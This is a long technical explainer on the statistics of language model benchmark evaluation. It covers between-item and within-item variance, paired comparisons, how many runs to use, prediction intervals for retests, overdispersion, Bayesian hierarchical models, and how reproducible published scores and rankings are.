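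An evaluator can also calculate an ICC for differences between systems instead of items. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) does this for agent configurations and uses the ICC to choose the number of runs. If each configuration's score is averaged over n runs, the share of variance between the averages that reflects real differences is n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC). With an ICC of 0.4, increasing from one run per configuration to six raises that share from 40% to 80%.

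### Clustered and paired standard errors

Most of these methods are decades old. Miller's 2024 paper did much to introduce them to language model evaluation, where developers commonly reported a score without any error bar. He borrowed *clustered standard errors* from the social sciences to deal with items that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. The method adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

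clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (result i − mean) × (result j − mean)

n is the number of results, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If results within a group are unrelated, the products tend to cancel. If they are always identical, the whole group counts as a single observation. Repeated attempts at an item also form a group.

The adjustment can be large. When Miller applied it to Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

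Miller also recommends *paired comparison*, which means subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item and working with the differences. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the models tend to do well on the same items. The luck of one model's attempt has no connection with the luck of the other's, so the covariance comes entirely from the items' difficulty. Pairing therefore reduces only the between-item part. If two models' success rates are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, it halves that part. Miller's own example gives a reduction of one third, but this is an arithmetical slip. It also inflates his estimate of the items needed to detect a 3-point difference, which should be about 730 instead of 969.

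*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the value of pairing with six models that all answered the same 1,497 questions and scored within 5.3 points of each other. A statistical model that accounted for each question's subject, but not for the individual question, understated the precision of the comparisons. Even with pairing, making many comparisons requires caution. Two of the 15 pairs of models seemed to differ in separate tests but no longer did after a correction for the number of tests.

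### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts of the variance in their test of 16 models. The problems came from the programming practice site LeetCode, whose own judge marked the solutions. Each model attempted every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 attempts. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it.

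The table gives results for three of the models with the detailed prompt. The last three columns show the full width of a 95% interval in percentage points.

| Model | Score | Between-item variance | Within-item variance | ICC | Width for new problems | Width if all attempts were independent | Width for these 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.59 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
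| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.188 | 0.055 | 0.78 | 18.2 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.218 | 0.011 | 0.95 | 18.6 | 8.4 | 1.9 |

The median ICC was 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 4, so intervals that treat the five attempts as independent are only about half as wide as they should be for generalizing to new problems.

To calculate the intervals for new problems, Zhou and colleagues used a *bootstrap*. They drew 99 problems at random from the 99, allowing repeats, then drew five runs for each in the same way and recomputed the score. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. They tested the procedure on simulated benchmarks with known true averages. The bootstrap intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time, as they should, while the intervals that assumed independence contained it only 60% to 72% of the time.

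The wide intervals for new problems left most of the ranking uncertain. The top three models scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%, and any of them could have been the best. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, in 14th place, had a rank that the data determined exactly.

Zhou and colleagues then examined how much additional runs could help. Even unlimited runs leave a variance of between / N, so repetition can reduce the variance of a single run by a factor of at most 1 + within / between. The median of this factor was 1.34, which would narrow an interval by only 14%. The possible narrowing was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, at 23%, and was 2% for Qwen-Turbo. With the minimal prompt, the median was about 12%. These medians cover 14 models and exclude two whose settings could not be kept consistent.

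The calculation depends on the five attempts being independent. If a provider had stored its first answer and returned it every time, the model would have appeared perfectly consistent. Zhou and colleagues sent all the requests through batch services that process them in an unknown order, so they could not check whether the models changed during the hours a batch took.

### Comparing every pair of models

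Wang reached a much more favourable view of repetition by studying differences between models. He collected results on individual questions from many evaluations and compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. For each pair, he split the variance of the difference into the same two parts:

- between-item: how much the gap between the two models' success rates varies from item to item;
- within-item: the sum of the two models' own within-item variances.

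To estimate the between-item part, an evaluator takes the variance of the differences in shares and subtracts each model's within-item variance divided by its number of runs. The subtraction matters more here than for a single score, because the same items are hard for similar models, which leaves little between-item variance in the differences. With five answers per question on the MATH500 test, omitting the subtraction produced errors of about 70% in the between-item part, even in a simulation with 2,000 questions. Adding questions does not reduce the error, because the same bias affects every question.

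The within-item part was larger on most evaluations. On MATH500, the standard error from the items was typically less than half that from the attempts. Averaging over attempts can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a typical case with 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to reach the usual 5% threshold without pairing or averaging. Either method alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

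Wang also compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that began from the same model. With one attempt per problem, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. When he averaged results over five consecutive stages of training, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

For most pairs of models, the total variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), where p is the score of one of the models, so the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. On a test of 500 items where both models score around 50%, that is 2.2 points. Wang explains this by assuming that success rates across items follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which clusters near 0 and 1, and that two similar models have the same rate on each item. Each model then has a within-item variance of p(1 − p)/2, and the two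 add up to p(1 − p). The rule fails on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, and Wang checked it only on tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect.

One drawback of averaging, which Wang acknowledges, is that with enough runs any consistent difference becomes statistically significant, however small. An evaluator still has to decide how large a difference matters. For example, if one model has a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and another has a 61% chance, many runs will establish that they differ, even though both would score 100% if they answered by majority vote over many attempts.

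### Why both findings hold

Zhou and colleagues measured how much repetition can narrow the interval around one model's score, and Wang measured the same for the difference between two models' scores. Wang's published data for SWE-bench Verified cover 150 models and contain both quantities. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from his data, and the others are calculated from them. The parts do not add up to the total because it is the squares of standard errors that add.

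| Quantity | Total standard error | Between-item part | Within-item part | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 2.2 points | 1.8 | 1.3 | 18% |
| Difference between two models | 1.9 points | 0.22 | 1.9 | 88% |

The 18% is close to Zhou and colleagues' median of 14%. Pairing cancels nearly all of the between-item variance because the same problems are difficult for these models, but it cannot cancel the within-item variance, which grows because both models contribute to it. Repeated runs can remove almost all of the remaining variance.

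Temperature also affects how the variance splits between and within items. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that most of the variance in paired comparisons was between items at a temperature of 0.2 and within items at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, and most of Wang's conclusions concern temperatures between 0.7 and 1. The split also depends on the mix of problem difficulties. In Wang's simple model, a single AI model has an ICC of 0.5, while Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 0.74 because the models they tested always passed or always failed most problems. They point out that a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would benefit more from repetition.

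Pairing and repetition do not guarantee a clear ranking. Zhou and colleagues used paired comparisons and still could not separate 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, for example, were 0.6 points apart. After five runs, within-item variance alone gives that difference a standard error of 1.4 points. Reducing this to 0.3 points would take more than 100 runs of each model, and the between-item variance would remain.

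Pairing helps most when an evaluator compares a model with itself at an earlier date. If nothing has changed, the success rate on every item is the same on both dates, so the between-item part of the difference is zero. The variance of the difference is then 2 × within / (N × R). For GPT-4.1, with five runs of the 99 problems on each date, the standard error would be 1.5 points. With a new sample of problems on each date, it would be about 6.3 points.

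### Choosing the number of runs

With a fixed number of attempts and an unlimited supply of free items, an evaluator gets the most precise estimate of one model's score on new tasks by attempting each item once. The total number of attempts, N × R, determines the within-item contribution to the variance, so only the between-item contribution can be reduced, by increasing N. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 attempts and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance. Attempting 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than attempting ten items 40 times each.

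Good items are not free, however, because somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues therefore include the cost of an item and the cost of an attempt. A budget pays for N × (item cost + R × attempt cost). Putting the resulting N into the formula for the variance of the score gives

variance = (between + within / R) × (item cost + R × attempt cost) / budget

As R increases, one part of this product rises in proportion to R and another falls in proportion to 1/R. The variance is lowest where the two are equal, at

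best R = √((within / between) × (item cost / attempt cost))

In their data, the ratio of within-problem to between-problem variance was about 0.28. With that ratio, five runs per problem would be the best choice if a new problem cost as much as 88 runs. Choosing slightly too many or too few runs matters little. If a new problem cost as much as 880 runs, the best number would be about 16, but using five would widen the confidence interval by only 1.3%. If it cost as much as about nine runs, using five would widen the interval by 9%.

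The formula assumes that all items cost the same, all attempts cost the same, and the evaluator can always obtain more items of the same kind. It also assumes that attempts are independent and that the results are meant to generalize to new items. For a fixed benchmark, more runs are the only way to improve precision.

To compare two models, an evaluator can use the same formula with the variances of the paired difference, counting one attempt by each model as a single attempt. This can give a very different answer. In Wang's SWE-bench Verified data, the ratio of within-item to between-item variance is about 0.5 for a single score and about 74 for a difference. If an item cost the same as one attempt, the best number of runs would be one for the score and about nine for the difference.

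These ratios are unknown before the first repeated run. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, which is enough for a rough estimate of both parts. In their data, increasing the number of runs from three to five narrowed the interval around the maximum benefit of repetition by only 15%. Repeated answers can also reveal faulty items. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2026) uses each item's share of correct answers to look for errors in benchmarks.

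*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance further, into parts for items, prompt wordings and repeated attempts, then predicts the standard error for any combination of the three. It recommends varying in a pilot whatever will vary in use. If scores depend heavily on prompt wording, an evaluator will gain more by trying several wordings than by repeating the same one.

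## How wide should the expected bounds on a new result be?

Before rerunning a test, an evaluator needs *expected bounds*, the range of scores that would be unremarkable if nothing had changed. The error bar published with a score usually shows how well the score estimates an underlying ability, so it can be far too narrow or far too wide to use as expected bounds for the next run.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

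A 95% *confidence interval* is a range for the true score, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true score 95% of the time. On a fixed set of items, its width shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate. A *prediction interval* is a range for a future result. It covers both the uncertainty in the baseline and the random variation in the new run, so it stays at least as wide as the ordinary spread of single runs.

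Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend prediction intervals for benchmark scores. If n baseline runs have an average of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, the average of n′ future runs should fall within

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′)

The term 1/n′ reflects chance variation in the new runs, and 1/n reflects uncertainty in the baseline. The multiplier t replaces the usual 1.96 because s is only an estimate. For a 95% interval, t is 2.78 with five baseline runs, 4.30 with three and 12.7 with two.

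In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, five runs of one configuration had a mean of 67.28 on a 100-point scale and a standard deviation of 0.94. The confidence interval for the true score is 66.1 to 68.4, while the prediction interval for a sixth run is 64.4 to 70.1. An evaluator who used the confidence interval to judge new runs would raise a false alarm on about a third of runs where nothing had changed.

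Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the prediction interval is narrow enough, for example one percentage point wide. At temperature zero with a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three runs. But three runs can agree by luck. Their standard deviation is less than half the true value about 22% of the time, and a rule that stops at the first narrow interval is more likely to stop in those cases. An estimate of the standard deviation from item-level results is steadier.

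### Fifty items and a baseline of 58%

Suppose a model averages 58% on a test of 50 items. The simple binomial standard error of one run is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = √(0.2436 / 50) = 7.0 points

This figure is calculated as if every result came from a newly sampled item and a new attempt. But when an unchanged model repeats the same items, the between-item variance cancels, leaving only the within-item variance.

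To estimate that part, the example borrows an intraclass correlation of 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues measured on their programming problems. The within-item variance is then (1 − 0.744) × 0.2436 = 0.0624, and the fixed-item standard error of one run is

√(0.0624 / 50) = 3.5 points

If the 58% is an average of five runs, the same data give very different intervals for different purposes.

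| What the interval is for | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True score on these 50 items | 1.6 points | 54.9% to 61.1% |
| True score on similar new items | 6.2 | 45.8% to 70.2% |
| Next run on the same items | 3.9 | 50.4% to 65.6% |
| Average of the next five runs on the same items | 2.2 | 53.6% to 62.4% |
| Next run on 50 new items | 9.4 | 39.7% to 76.3% |

For the next run on the same items, the bounds are 58% plus or minus 7.6 points. They would narrow to plus or minus 6.9 points if the baseline were known exactly, and widen to plus or minus 9.8 points if it came from a single run.

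Real repeated runs also vary less than the binomial formula implies. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists the scores of 28 runs on two competition mathematics tests of 30 problems each. The standard deviation was 5.8 points on AIME 2024, where the binomial formula gives 8.3, and 5.9 points on AIME 2025, where it gives 9.1. These ratios imply intraclass correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.6, lower than the borrowed 0.744, so evaluators should replace the borrowed value with their own once they have repeated runs.

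### Detecting a four-point fall

A fall of 4 points on this test means two fewer correct answers per run. With a two-sided 5% false alarm rate, the evaluator reports a change when the new average is more than 1.96 standard errors from the baseline. For 80% power, the true fall must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, so that four results in five land beyond it. Four points must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, which requires a standard error of 4 / 2.80 = 1.428 points. Against a well-measured baseline, the number of new runs is

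with the fixed-item figure: (3.53 / 1.428)² = 6.1, so 7 runs

with the binomial figure: (6.98 / 1.428)² = 23.9, so 24 runs

An evaluator using the binomial calculation would run 1,200 attempts when 350 are enough. In general, the number of runs needed is 2.80² × within / (N × change²), where N is the number of items. Solving for change gives the smallest change that a given number of runs can reliably detect.

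| New runs | Expected bounds, well-measured baseline | Smallest fall detected with 80% power | The same, if the baseline has equally few runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.9 points | 9.9 points | 14.0 points |
| 3 | ±4.0 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 7 | ±2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | ±2.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 20 | ±1.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The second and third columns differ because a true fall that only just reaches the edge of the bounds goes unnoticed half the time.

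The baseline should have more runs than any single retest. With ten baseline runs, detecting the 4-point fall with 80% power takes 16 new runs. With six or fewer baseline runs, no number of new runs is enough. A baseline score that is too high or too low by chance also biases every later comparison in the same direction.

The estimate of seven runs depends on the borrowed intraclass correlation. Across the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, this correlation ranged from 0.59, which would require ten runs, to 0.95, which would require two. A correlation of 0.5 would require 12. An evaluator who cares only about falls in the score can use a one-sided test, which needs five runs instead of seven but won't flag an unexplained rise. All these figures apply to a single planned comparison; daily testing needs stricter limits.

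### Failures that affect a whole run

The 3.5-point figure leaves out disturbances that affect many items in the same run, such as an overloaded server that makes them time out. If the random errors on any two of a run's N items have a correlation of c, the variance of the run's score is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1) × c, called the design effect. With 50 items, a correlation of just 0.02 nearly doubles the variance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that correlated errors can make uncertainty estimates too small even when the average remains usable.

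More runs do not average out a disturbance that they all share. Suppose server conditions typically move the score up or down by 2 points from day to day, and the evaluator makes all seven new runs on one afternoon. The standard error of their average is then √(1.33² + 2²) = 2.4 points instead of 1.3. Bounds of ±2.6 points would give false alarms about 28% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Spreading the runs over seven days would average out most of the disturbance.

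Whole-run effects may explain an outlier in *Evaluation is All You Need*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, 27 of the 28 runs scored between 62.1% and 69.7%. The other scored 75.8%, about five standard deviations above the average of those 27. Independent luck on each question would almost never produce a score that high.

Even an agent's consistency can differ between two series of runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a benchmark's tasks repeatedly with Claude Sonnet as the agent. The outcome varied between runs on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one series and, with the same configuration, on 46.0% of 50 of those tasks in another. If the 50 had been drawn at random, about 13 would have been expected to vary, but 23 did. Bounds set from the first series would have been too narrow for the second.

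The best protection is to spread the baseline over several days and calculate the standard deviation of the daily averages, which includes disturbances of this kind. If this standard deviation clearly exceeds the item-level prediction, the evaluator should use it with the t multiplier.

### When the items change as well

Some evaluators replace their items regularly so that models cannot learn the answers. The bounds must then include the full between-item variance, and they widen further when items come from a common source, because those items resemble one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports scores on sets of 100 school mathematics problems drawn from templates that generate many variants. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each.

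A small pilot predicted this increase well. Qiu used the templates of 15 original questions to forecast that the standard deviation on other questions would grow by a factor of 3.49, and measured a factor of 3.52. On SWE-bench Verified, whose software tasks come from 12 code repositories, results from ten earlier systems predicted the growth for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories. Individual systems differed considerably, so the forecast is better suited to planning than to judging a particular result. Ordinary intervals ignore that questions share templates, so in the ten-template sets they contained the true score only about half the time. Widening them by the pilot's factor restored coverage to 93% or more.

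### Overdispersion

Data are *overdispersed* if they vary more than a binomial model predicts. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), found strong overdispersion on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. They started from the Rasch model, a method from educational testing that assigns an ability to each agent and a difficulty to each task. The difference between the two determines the predicted success rate p.

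In the binomial version, every attempt is an independent toss at that rate. In the *beta-binomial* version, each pair of agent and task has its own rate, drawn from a distribution around p, and all the attempts share it. A parameter κ controls how closely the rates cluster around p. The number of successes in n attempts then has a variance of

n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)]

When κ is small, an agent's attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together. The beta-binomial version fitted much better on both benchmarks. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) had ten models search for 95 known software vulnerabilities four times each, with and without background information. The beta-binomial version again predicted the results far better than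 the binomial one.

Intervals that ignore such correlation can miss the true value. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, which estimates how often model judges accept wrong answers, binomial intervals missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. Beta-binomial intervals, which allow for correlation, contained it in 31.

The beta-binomial model separates an agent's general ability and a task's general difficulty from everything else, but κ combines all the remaining causes of variation. A lasting cause, such as an agent being unusually good at geometry, cancels on a retest with the same items, like any other difference in difficulty, but a temporary one widens the bounds. For example, a change in the server's software might help on some tasks and hurt on others for a week. If 5% of the between-item variance in the 50-item example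 were temporary, it would add a standard error of 1.3 points on each date, as much as ordinary luck contributes after seven runs.

Results from a single date are not enough to distinguish these causes, so overdispersion alone does not justify wider bounds for a retest. κ also cannot detect an overloaded server that lowers one run's score on every item, because the model uses only the number of successes on each task, not which run each success came from. If each run has its own independent disturbance, repeated attempts at the same task remain independent of one another. Measuring these effects requires runs on several dates and a statistical model with separate terms for run and date.

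### Small samples and extreme scores

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that relying on it is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model answers all 50 items correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. If it answers 47 of the 50 correctly, the interval runs from 87.4% to an impossible 100.6%.

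To measure the problem more generally, they simulated 20,000 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), with known success rates. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, and a perfect score gives a bootstrap interval of zero width because every resample is perfect too.

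They recommend two alternatives for a single run on independent items. The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate from which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed one. For an observed share p̂ and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2N ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

The other is a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. After S correct answers out of N, it is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For 50 correct out of 50, both give a lower limit of about 93%. The older Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For the baseline of 58%, the choice of method makes little difference. A single run gives 44.3% to 71.7% with the normal approximation and 44.2% to 70.6% with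 Wilson's formula.

None of these formulas suits pooled repeated runs, because they all assume independent results. For a fixed set of items, Zhou and colleagues simulated five runs on 99 problems to test the normal interval based on within-item variance. Its coverage ranged from 91.3% to 94.5% and was lowest for the most consistent model, whose variance estimate depended on a few unstable problems. In the extreme case, two baseline runs agree on every item, so the estimated within-item variance is zero and any later difference looks like a change. The evaluator then needs more runs or information from another source.

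### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis can supply such information. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data arrive, and combines it with the results to produce a *posterior*. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model and prior are right. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute, designed partly for agent evaluations with fewer than 20 results, where one task can cost hundreds of dollars.

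Their models are *hierarchical*, meaning that they represent attempts within items, items within subject areas and so on, and estimate all the levels together. This produces *partial pooling*, in which estimates based on little data move towards the average of their group. Suppose the model in the 50-item example fails an item in all five baseline attempts. With a beta distribution that matches the 58% average and the correlation of 0.744, the estimated success rate on that item is 3.7% rather than zero, so a later success would be unusual but possible.

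Hierarchical models can also include terms for prompts, agent software or dates, which separates sources of variation that a single standard error combines. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for small simulated tests with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters produced intervals with the right coverage. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a successor to the HiBayES paper, compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap of whole clusters. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray handle unlabelled clusters by grouping prompts according to numerical representations of their meaning. This reduced the error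 of performance estimates by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts.

Simpler methods offer some of the same advantages. In HiBayES's first demonstration, a Claude model scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two scores. An evaluator could get a similar midpoint by averaging the two scores. According to *Don't Pass@𝑘*, a Bayesian method with a uniform prior ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores, so it adds an interval but doesn't change the ranking.

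Bayesian models require the evaluator to make extra choices. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that priors give researchers freedom to influence the result, but argue that stating the priors openly lets others criticise them. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking before fitting that these imply sensible scores. The evaluator must also confirm that the fitting algorithm has converged. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors, because an informative prior narrows the interval but introduces bias if it is wrong.

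In monitoring, a strong prior can hide the change that the evaluator is looking for. Suppose the evaluator's prior is that the model's true score is still close to 58%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a single new run scores 50%. The posterior estimate is 56.1%, so a measured fall of 8 points becomes an estimated fall of 1.9. Such a small estimate is reasonable if large changes are rare, but a provider may have replaced the model overnight. Reporting the result with a weak prior as well is a sensible precaution.

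### Choosing a tolerance

The *tolerance* is the smallest change worth acting on. It depends on the consequences of a change, whereas the expected bounds depend on noise and shrink with every additional run. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on a 100-question test 90 times through each of two providers. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounted to less than one answer per run, and few users would need to act on it.

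An evaluator should choose the tolerance before seeing the new results, by weighing the effort of investigating a harmless change against the damage from leaving a harmful one in place. A required minimum score can determine the tolerance. If a company will deploy the model only above 55%, a baseline of 58% leaves a margin of 3 points, and detecting a fall of that size takes 11 runs in the 50-item example. If the budget allows only three runs, the smallest fall the test can reliably detect is 5.7 points. Raising the tolerance to 5.7 points would allow scores below 55%, so the evaluator has to find more money, add items or accept that smaller falls will often go unnoticed.

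A tolerance also lets evaluators conclude that nothing important has changed. Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two models as equivalent if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. That rule is unreliable with little data, because a wide interval can contain almost any narrow one. A better method is to check that the whole interval for the difference lies within the tolerance. By convention this is a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5%. With seven new runs, a well-measured baseline and a tolerance of 4 points, the interval extends 2.2 points either side of the measured difference. A measured difference below 1.8 points therefore shows that the true change is smaller than the tolerance, and an unchanged model would pass about 82% of the time. A single run could never pass, because its interval extends 5.8 points either side.

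The average score can stay within its tolerance even when the result on one item changes completely. If the model goes from always passing one of the 50 items to always failing it, the average falls by only 2 points, well within a tolerance of 4. When that item tests whether the model refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator should set a separate tolerance for it and run it enough times to check that tolerance reliably.

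## How reproducible are published evaluation results?

Reproducing a published evaluation can mean getting the same outputs, a score within the expected bounds, or the same ranking of models. Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting another. A rerun can change many individual answers and still give almost the same score. If two models have nearly equal scores, a one-point change in each can reverse their ranking.

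### The same outputs

The strictest standard of reproducibility is identical text, which commercial models often fail to produce even at temperature zero because of rounding errors. Under a looser standard, the wording can change as long as each answer stays right or stays wrong. Singh and Vempati (2026) measured this in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* by running ten models on their own workstation, five times each, on 28 tasks in which a model prepares or checks files for particle physics software. Of the 280 pairings of model and task, 231 (82.5%) had the same outcome in all five runs.

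Some models answer much more consistently across runs than others. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4-family models changed their answers on about 35% of the problems, and Grok-4 on about 10%.

Stored outputs also let other teams check the scoring. Singh and Vempati found that two of their scoring programs required details missing from the prompts, such as a particular name for the output directory. They corrected the programs and rescored the stored outputs, and on one task passes rose from zero to four out of 42.

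### The same score

Scores are much steadier than individual answers if the test is long enough. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of six Arabic-centred models, reports three runs per benchmark that differed only in random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The least stable benchmark was AA-LCR-Ar, which has 100 questions about long documents.

Short tests in other studies vary more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran small reasoning models repeatedly on mathematics tests. The table combines results from all three studies. Its last column shows the largest standard deviation that independent random variation on each item could produce, calculated as 50 points divided by the square root of the number of items.

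| Test | Items | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Largest possible from luck on separate items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPToolBench, tasks passed (average of ten models) | 28 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| HEPToolBench, partial credit (same runs) | 28 | 1.3 | 9.4 |
| AIME'24 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B) | 30 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| AA-LCR-Ar (average of Jais 3 models) | 100 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| AraDiCE-Culture (average of Jais 3 models) | 180 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
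| MATH500 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B) | 500 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| ArabicMMLU (average of Jais 3 models) | about 14,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In Jais 3, scores vary less between runs on ArabicMMLU than on AA-LCR-Ar, mostly because ArabicMMLU has about 140 times as many questions. That difference alone should make its scores vary about 12 times less, which would reduce the 3.1 points seen on AA-LCR-Ar to about 0.3. The models also score higher on ArabicMMLU, which reduces the variation further.

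HEPToolBench, by contrast, is stable because its score gives partial credit. That score has a standard deviation of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same runs count only complete passes, the standard deviation is nearly three times as large. Both measures spread the models about equally. Across all 42 deployments in the study, scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.95 and passes from 1 to 20 out of 28. But the two are not interchangeable, since one response earned 0.96 and still failed because it got an essential requirement wrong.

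The main HEPToolBench leaderboard uses a single run per model. Runs were repeated five times for ten models, and for seven of these the published score lay within the range of the repeats. We would expect about seven if nothing had changed, since a sixth run has a two-in-three chance of falling between the lowest and highest of five others.

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across random seeds, with the largest on tests of 30 and 40 problems. The 15-point figure looks more like the gap between the best and worst runs than a standard deviation, since it is well above the table's limit for 30 problems and no standard deviation in their main results exceeds 9. Their advice to average at least ten runs on tests this small is still sound. For the AIME'24 model in the table, averaging ten runs reduces the standard error on those 30 problems from 4.8 points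 to 1.5.

### The same ranking

Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues tested their eight models in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each of these four settings three times, apparently producing 12 single-run rankings, which they call slices. They compared each slice with the ranking from all three runs in the same setting. At least one pair of models changed places in 10 of the 12 slices.

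A swap in just one of the 28 possible pairs counted as a change in the ranking, and some models were very close. Grok-4 led o3-mini by 79.7% to 77.5%. Given the consistency that Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues measured for these two models, a true lead of that size would reverse in about one in five single runs. Grok-4's 16-point lead over the third model, Claude Opus 4, would almost never reverse. Tests of whether each model differed significantly from Grok-4 had the same results with one run as with three. Single runs therefore mostly misplace models that are too close to rank with confidence anyway. Zhou and colleagues found that more runs don't always separate neighbouring models in a ranking.

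Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a second run removes about 83% of the ranking reversals and a third removes the rest. This is too optimistic, because they count reversals against the ranking from all three runs. Three runs match that ranking by definition, and any two of them supply two thirds of its data. A fairer test would compare the ranking from two runs with one from a separate set of runs.

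Singh and Vempati are more cautious about their own leaderboard. They present its top three models, which passed 20, 19 and 19 tasks, as a leading group without a definite order. In their repeated runs, a single model's total varied by up to three tasks.

### When another team runs the test

The repeated runs of Jais 3 and HEPToolBench show how closely a team can reproduce its own results. A different team usually uses its own software, hardware and settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed 21 published reasoning models whose developers had, between them, used at least seven software packages, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and from one to 64 attempts per problem.

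They then reran many of these models on a single standard setup. Several were versions of the 1.5B DeepSeek model in the table, further trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The developers of OpenRS, a group of three such versions, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the rerun, the original model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten seeds, and the three OpenRS versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these differences was significant. The results rule out a 10-point gain on this test, but not a gain of two or three points.

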